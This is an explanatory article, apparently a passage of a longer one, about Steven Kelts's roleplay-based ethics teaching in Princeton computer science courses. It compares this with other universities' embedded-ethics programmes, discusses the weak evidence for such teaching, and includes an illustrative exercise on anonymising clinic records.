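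*A Serious Game for Introducing Software Engineering Ethics to University Students* (Xenos and Velli, 2018) describes an older game in which the player guides a software engineer called Rose through a week of dilemmas. Among 144 students in Greece who played it, the average score on a ten-question knowledge test rose from 68 to 81 out of 100, although they took the same test twice and there was again no comparison group. Rose gets a promotion if the player chooses well and loses her job after repeated violations. In an Agile Ethics roleplay, by contrast, money and promotion are among the pressures that make the ethical choice harder, which is closer to the problem Kelts expects his students to face.

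### From the classroom to the company

Kelts wants companies to rely more on their engineers' judgment because the engineers know the product best. They choose the data and hear from researchers how people are likely to use the product, so they can spot some problems earlier than an ethics review board could. If a manager just gives them a harm to avoid and a numerical target, they will probably find the quickest way to meet it. Engineers who have argued about the harm and come to care about it may find other things that need changing. Kelts doesn't want to make each engineer responsible for everything colleagues do, because he thinks that leads to burnout.

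This is a good argument for involving engineers early, but a weaker one for leaving decisions to them. A review board knows less about the product, but it may have the authority to stop a launch, and its members' pay may depend less on that launch. The argument also assumes that engineers know how their product works. Teams that leave much of their coding to AI might know less about their product, or have more time to think about its effects. Neither Kelts, in the Pondering AI interview, nor Foster-Hanson and colleagues discuss such teams. Kelts returned to the training of computer scientists in October 2025 on another podcast, Ethical Machines (2025), where the discussion covered whether the pressures they will face at work call for something different from a philosophy class.

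Google has tried a similar approach with working engineers. Ben Zevenbergen, an ethics adviser at the company, presented its Moral Imagination workshops at Princeton in April 2023. He wrote in the talk's abstract, *Moral Imagination in Technology Development* (Princeton University, 2023), that technologists were generally eager to deal with ethical questions but lacked time, a shared vocabulary and a place to discuss them. According to Kelts, the workshops give engineers very brief explanations of ideas such as duty and harm, then a science fiction scenario related to their work. A team working on software that responds to emotions might represent an alien who has brought an orb that will make everyone happy, and argue for using it. The fiction lets engineers discuss their product's purpose at some distance from it. Agile Ethics keeps the deadlines and career incentives in the story, so it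 gives more practice with the later stages, intent and behaviour.

Practice may still have little effect when engineers face real deadlines, stock options and a chief executive who can reverse a team's decision. Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, raised a similar objection with Kelts, suggesting that staff might see the training as merely performative. He compared ethical work to caring for a sick child or a bereaved niece, which feels like a sacrifice at first but over time becomes "utterly and completely who you are". He said managers have to commit first, by giving teams time to practise and accepting the short delays that ethical work can cause.

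The comparison may explain how an engineer's intentions grow stronger, but not how they survive a chief executive's veto. Kelts's reply largely concedes the objection, because it makes the training depend on managers who do not receive it. He asks less of individual engineers, who need the courage to say "I have concerns about this" but need not become whistleblowers. Students can rehearse that in class. Foster-Hanson and colleagues ask whether students who say they would put society's goals first will do so once they are "employees with bills to pay". They suggest studying courses with internships or real projects, where researchers could compare students' survey answers with their decisions about actual software.

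## Integrated Ethics in computer science courses, and work outside Princeton

By April 2025, Kelts had designed ethics material for about a dozen Princeton computer science courses over four years, according to Schwarz. This work, called Integrated Ethics, includes the Agile Ethics roleplays and exercises that take less class time.

The roleplays started outside technical courses. In autumn 2022, Princeton's Council on Science and Technology, which promotes scientific literacy across the university, sponsored sessions on a mental health app, a video generator and cybersecurity in open source software. Princeton University (2023) lists all three in the programme's news. By spring 2023, Kelts was using roleplays in his policy course, "Tech/Ethics", almost certainly the course in the 2023 student survey.

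Kelts next tried to bring the roleplays into computer science. In April 2023 he and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who was about to become director of CITP, applied for $100,000 from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They planned to use the roleplays that autumn in "Ethics of Computing", Princeton's first computer science course devoted to social and moral dilemmas. They also hoped to write more than twenty for other courses, including ones on algorithms, machine learning and security. Kelts's later biographies mention grants from the Council and from Google but none from Mozilla, so the application probably failed.

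Kelts and Narayanan objected to standard case studies because students know in advance that something went wrong. Early results from their pilot suggested that people who read cases labelled this way might become falsely confident about handling the next one. The later published study didn't support this, as Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that students were about equally confident whether or not a product description mentioned ethical concerns. Using unlabelled problems still makes practical sense because engineers usually have to find the problem themselves.

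Kelts had also moved some way from the Princeton Dialogues, the project that first interested him in the subject. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who created the Dialogues with the politics professor Melissa Lane, wanted to "take ethics seriously as a discipline", as he put it in Princeton University's *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Kelts wants students to learn to put their computing skills to socially constructive uses, and he told Schwarz that Integrated Ethics is "not about adding philosophy to the computer science classroom".

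### Choosing an exercise

Kelts designs and runs a roleplay for many courses. For others, he helps find ethics material for problem sets and other short assignments. When students are building their own projects, he sometimes meets with them individually to do an ethical impact assessment, working out whom a proposed project could affect and how.

He told Schwarz that every class is different, and he gives no formula for choosing. He seems to start from the work students are already doing, using individual meetings when everyone is building something different and a data exercise when everyone is learning to handle data.

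Aleksandra Korolova's course was entirely about ethics and computing, so a roleplay fitted easily. Her students roleplayed the skin cancer case in autumn 2024 to try out ideas they had already studied. Andrés Monroy-Hernández, who works on human-computer interaction, had also been teaching ethics before he met Kelts. For a recent introductory course, he scheduled two ethics lectures, one by a blind Google researcher who works on AI and accessibility. He then added two roleplay sessions.

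Both professors had already made room for ethics, so neither course is a hard test of whether it can fit into technical teaching. Marcel Dall'Agnol had less room, because in summer 2024 he was co-teaching an introductory course for students with no background in computer science and had to cover both mathematics and coding. He had planned a single guest lecture on ethics. Kelts worked with him on a lecture, case studies for the precepts (Princeton's small discussion classes) and a technical assignment about confidentiality and privacy.

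### Anonymising a data set

Dall'Agnol's students had to anonymise a data set, and they argued about how much information to remove. Schwarz doesn't describe the data set, but an invented example shows why they could disagree. Suppose a campus clinic has deleted the names from these records and wants to share them.

| Record (illustration) | Birth year | Home town | Sport | Reason for visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
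| 1 | 2004 | Trenton | Rowing | Asthma |
| 2 | 2004 | Trenton | None | Anxiety |
| 3 | 2004 | Newark | None | Flu |
| 4 | 2005 | Newark | Rowing | Anxiety |
| 5 | 2005 | Trenton | None | Flu |
| 6 | 2005 | Newark | None | Anxiety |

Each of the six patients has a different combination of birth year, town and sport. A classmate who knows that a rower from Newark visited the clinic can pick out record 4 and learn that the visit was for anxiety. The clinic can prevent this by deleting more columns, but each deletion makes the file less useful.

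| Columns left beside the reason for visit (illustration) | Patients with a unique combination | Question the file can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year, town, sport | 6 of 6 | None |
| Birth year, town | 2 of 6 | Do rowers have more breathing problems? |
| Birth year | 0 of 6 | Do flu cases cluster in one town? |
| None | 0 of 6 | Does anxiety vary with age? |

Counting unique combinations misses some leaks. Suppose the classmate also knows that the rower was born in 2005. After the clinic deletes the sport column, records 4 and 6 both fit, so the classmate can't tell which one belongs to the rower. But both patients came in for anxiety, so the classmate still learns why the rower went.

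Kelts's 2023 course covered this threat, and Foster-Hanson and colleagues cite two well-known demonstrations of it. Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified Netflix subscribers by comparing film ratings with the names removed to public reviews. Latanya Sweeney matched Washington State hospital records without names to newspaper stories about people who had been hospitalized.

Dall'Agnol liked that the case studies had no single correct answer and that "you could always argue both ways". In the clinic example, a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement could reasonably receive more columns than the clinic would post online. Some answers are still plainly wrong, such as deleting only the names. The exercise also takes little time away from programming, because a student can write a short program to count the unique combinations before deciding what to do about them.

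### Separate courses and visiting philosophers

Korolova told Schwarz that computer science now has so much technical depth that "there just isn't time to study everything". She thought many courses with no direct link to ethics would still benefit from Kelts's tools. Professors who give him an hour of class time have to cut other material.

A separate ethics course avoids that trade-off and leaves time for theory. Another advantage, according to Foster-Hanson and colleagues, is that students choose the course and commit to it for a whole semester. But an elective can miss students who have no interest in ethics, whereas an exercise in a required programming course reaches everyone enrolled. The application to Mozilla acknowledged that students focused on marketable skills don't always see why ethics matters, and proposed bringing in people from industry to persuade them.

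Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme also works inside existing courses, but philosophers teach the ethics. Graduate and postdoctoral fellows develop the modules together in a weekly seminar, according to the teaching resource website Explore AI Ethics. Students learn to identify an ethical issue, reason about it, explain their position and design systems accordingly. Stanford launched its first computer ethics course in 1989 and has since started an embedded programme, as described in the university's *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*. The University of Toronto pairs each technical topic with an ethical one, and its *Modules* includes a class on addiction and computer game design.

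Kelts is also a visitor from outside computer science, so his approach differs from Harvard's mostly in what students do. Students in a Harvard module focus more on reasoning through a position and explaining it, while those in a Kelts roleplay focus more on making a decision with other people as the facts change. The anonymisation assignment falls between the two and would fit well in either programme.

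Harvard also has a team to write its modules, while Schwarz describes Kelts as designing and often running the Princeton exercises himself. This reliance on Kelts could limit how far Integrated Ethics can spread. Dean and Nourbakhsh describe another approach, used at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Teaching Ethics by Teaching Ethics Pedagogy*. Computer science instructors there lacked the time and expertise to write ethics modules, so students in an ethics and robotics course wrote them. *Ethical Reflection Modules for CS 1*, an online collection for beginners, saves class time by building ethics into programming practice. For example, students might learn to write a loop by working on a design problem that affects people.

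There is little evidence about which approach works best. The 2023 Princeton survey found greater moral awareness among students who had taken a separate ethics course, but could not show that the course caused it. *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?* (2022), by Diane Horton and colleagues at Toronto, reported that students became more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it after embedded modules. Those are changes in attitude, and a confident student may still miss an ethical problem. Neither study compared the two formats. The organisers of a $400,000 national study of AI ethics teaching, described in *National Science Foundation Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) Program*, write that there is little research on how programmes compare or what makes them effective.

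No published study has tested Integrated Ethics in technical courses. Schwarz wrote her article for the department's own website, and the professors and students she quotes all praise the exercises. Their praise shows that colleagues want to work with Kelts and that some students enjoy the classes, but it doesn't measure learning. Monroy-Hernández suspects that students will remember the roleplays better than a traditional lecture. He could test this by giving half a class a lecture and the other half a roleplay on the same case, then months later setting everyone a design problem with a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

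Outside class, Kelts was also leading a weekly undergraduate discussion over tea in September 2025 as part of Integrated Ethics, according to Princeton University's *Tech Ethics Action* (2025). Students could debate real cases, hear about projects and perhaps find a co-founder for a company. The series was still running in November.

### Graduate students, non-profits and companies

Kelts has also worked with doctoral students through GradFutures, the Princeton Graduate School's professional development programme. Valenti reports in *Graduate students explore the ethics of artificial intelligence* that the school's "Ethics of AI" group began with nineteen students from various disciplines. Kelts was running it by April 2023. He encouraged students in all fields to apply their expertise to technology ethics and helped some look for jobs in industry. He won a university-wide award for this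 work, probably the Clio Hall Award, judging by a web link in the application to Mozilla.

His non-profit work began before the roleplays, in 2020, when he and former students founded Kalos Academy, a volunteer organisation that mentors students from low-income families and those who are the first in their family to attend university. He later advised the Responsible AI Institute on ethics and directed All Tech Is Human's network of universities. His later biographies use "has been" instead of "is" for both roles, which suggests that they have ended, although "has been" can also describe a role that continues.

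| Work | Dates in the record | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GradFutures group on AI ethics | Running it in April 2023; "has led" it by May 2024 | Probably past |
| Kalos Academy | Founded 2020; still represented it in April 2023 | Unclear |
| Responsible AI Institute, ethics adviser | "Is" in November 2024; "has been" in 2026 | Probably past |
| All Tech Is Human, network director | Listed by May 2024 and in November 2025; "has been" in 2026 | Probably past |
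| Council on Science and Technology grants | First by autumn 2022; biographies mention one in 2024 and two in 2026 | End dates not given |
| Google grant | Held by April 2023 | End date not given; student study published in 2025 |
| Consulting for companies | Described in April 2022 | Unclear |

Tech Policy Press lists Kelts as a contributor, which normally means he has written for the site. His biography there mentions only his article on the technology firm, so it does not show what he argued.

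Little is known about the consulting either. Technically Human named no clients. Kelts told Pondering AI that he had run modified Agile Ethics workshops in smaller companies, partly to win support for the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Companies using the framework are meant to consider matters such as privacy, bias and how a system performs after release. Kelts thinks a team that has acted out a privacy failure will see the paperwork as more than "a box to tick". He said that people who arrive grumbling about another corporate training usually start making arguments within a few minutes. That is encouraging, but he gave no evidence that these teams later built anything differently.

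### The Google grant

Google gave Kelts a seed grant to apply his findings in companies. According to his Princeton profile, he was to look at the "uses and misuses of utilitarian logic" by engineers on Agile teams. Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing.

Suppose a team considers a feature that would save a million users ten seconds a day but help stalkers find fifty people. Utilitarian reasoning is useful here because it makes the team count the harm to those fifty, who may not be customers. The team would misuse it by counting only the time saved, because that is what its software measures. It is harder to decide whether enough saved time could ever outweigh the danger to fifty people. Some utilitarians would accept that in principle, but many other philosophers would not. It is unclear from Kelts's profile which kinds of reasoning he counts as misuse.

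Some of the Google-funded work is public. Foster-Hanson and colleagues acknowledge Google's funding for their study, but they surveyed students and did not examine how working engineers use utilitarian reasoning. None of Kelts's biographies cites a result on that question. The grant was for studying the "Ethics of Innovation" according to the application to Mozilla, but for studying the results of the roleplays according to the 2024 CITP seminar notice. Kelts may have had one broad grant or more than one.

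Google has an interest in the outcome, since Kelts argues for giving engineers more say in ethical decisions and a technology company might prefer that to outside control. The student study has some protection against bias because the researchers registered their main predictions in advance, posted their data and reported results that were unflattering to the industry, including students' greater pessimism about developers' motives. A study inside companies would need similar openness, and probably access to teams whose employers could block publication.

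The conference programme of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics (APPE, 2026) lists a talk by Kelts on the student study for 6 March 2026 in St. Louis. He was also due to join a panel that morning on how to teach ethics to engineering students over the next decade.
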